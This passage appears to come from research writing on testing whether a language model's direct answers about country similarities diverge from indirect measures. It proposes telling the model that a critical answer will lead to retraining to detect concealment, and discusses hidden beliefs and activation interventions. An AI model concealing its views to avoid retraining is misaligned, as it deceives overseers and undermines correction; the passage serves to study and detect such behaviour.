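| Explanation | The mismatch should shrink when the researcher |
|---|---|
| Different questions | matches the wording, names and answer options |
| Noise | averages over more wordings or corrects for reliability |
| Training | uses the same model from before its chat training |
| Concealment | removes the reason to give a safe answer but keeps the question |

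Comparing sensitive pairs of countries with ordinary ones would help narrow the possible explanations. Suppose the corrected correlation is 0.95 for pairs such as Norway and Portugal but 0.40 for pairs whose relations are in dispute. General differences between the tasks should affect both sets, so training or concealment would be a more likely explanation for the gap. To distinguish these, the researcher could tell the model in some runs that a critical answer will lead to retraining and in others that nobody will act on it. A trained habit of cautious phrasing should appear in both conditions, whereas concealment should depend on the stakes. The model might still be responding to the extra sentence itself, since harmless changes of context also change comparisons of countries. A control sentence of the same length that mentions no consequences for the model would help rule this out.

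A mismatch by itself does not show a hidden belief, because a model can produce two conflicting answers from the same information, with neither more genuine than the other. Suppose it stores a cultural similarity of 9 and a political similarity of 1 for North and South Korea. If the rating prompt leads it to weigh the two equally, the rating is 5. If the question "Are they similar countries?" leads it to give politics a weight of 0.8, the result is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the model answers "no".

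A mismatch alone gives no reason to trust the indirect measure over the model's own statements, though researchers often assume that the indirect measure reveals what the model really thinks. A stronger case would require that the same relation between countries appears across several indirect tasks, that it predicts how the model treats those countries elsewhere, and that the model denies it only when an honest answer has a downside. Researchers could then intervene on the activations that carry the relation to test whether they also affect the denial.
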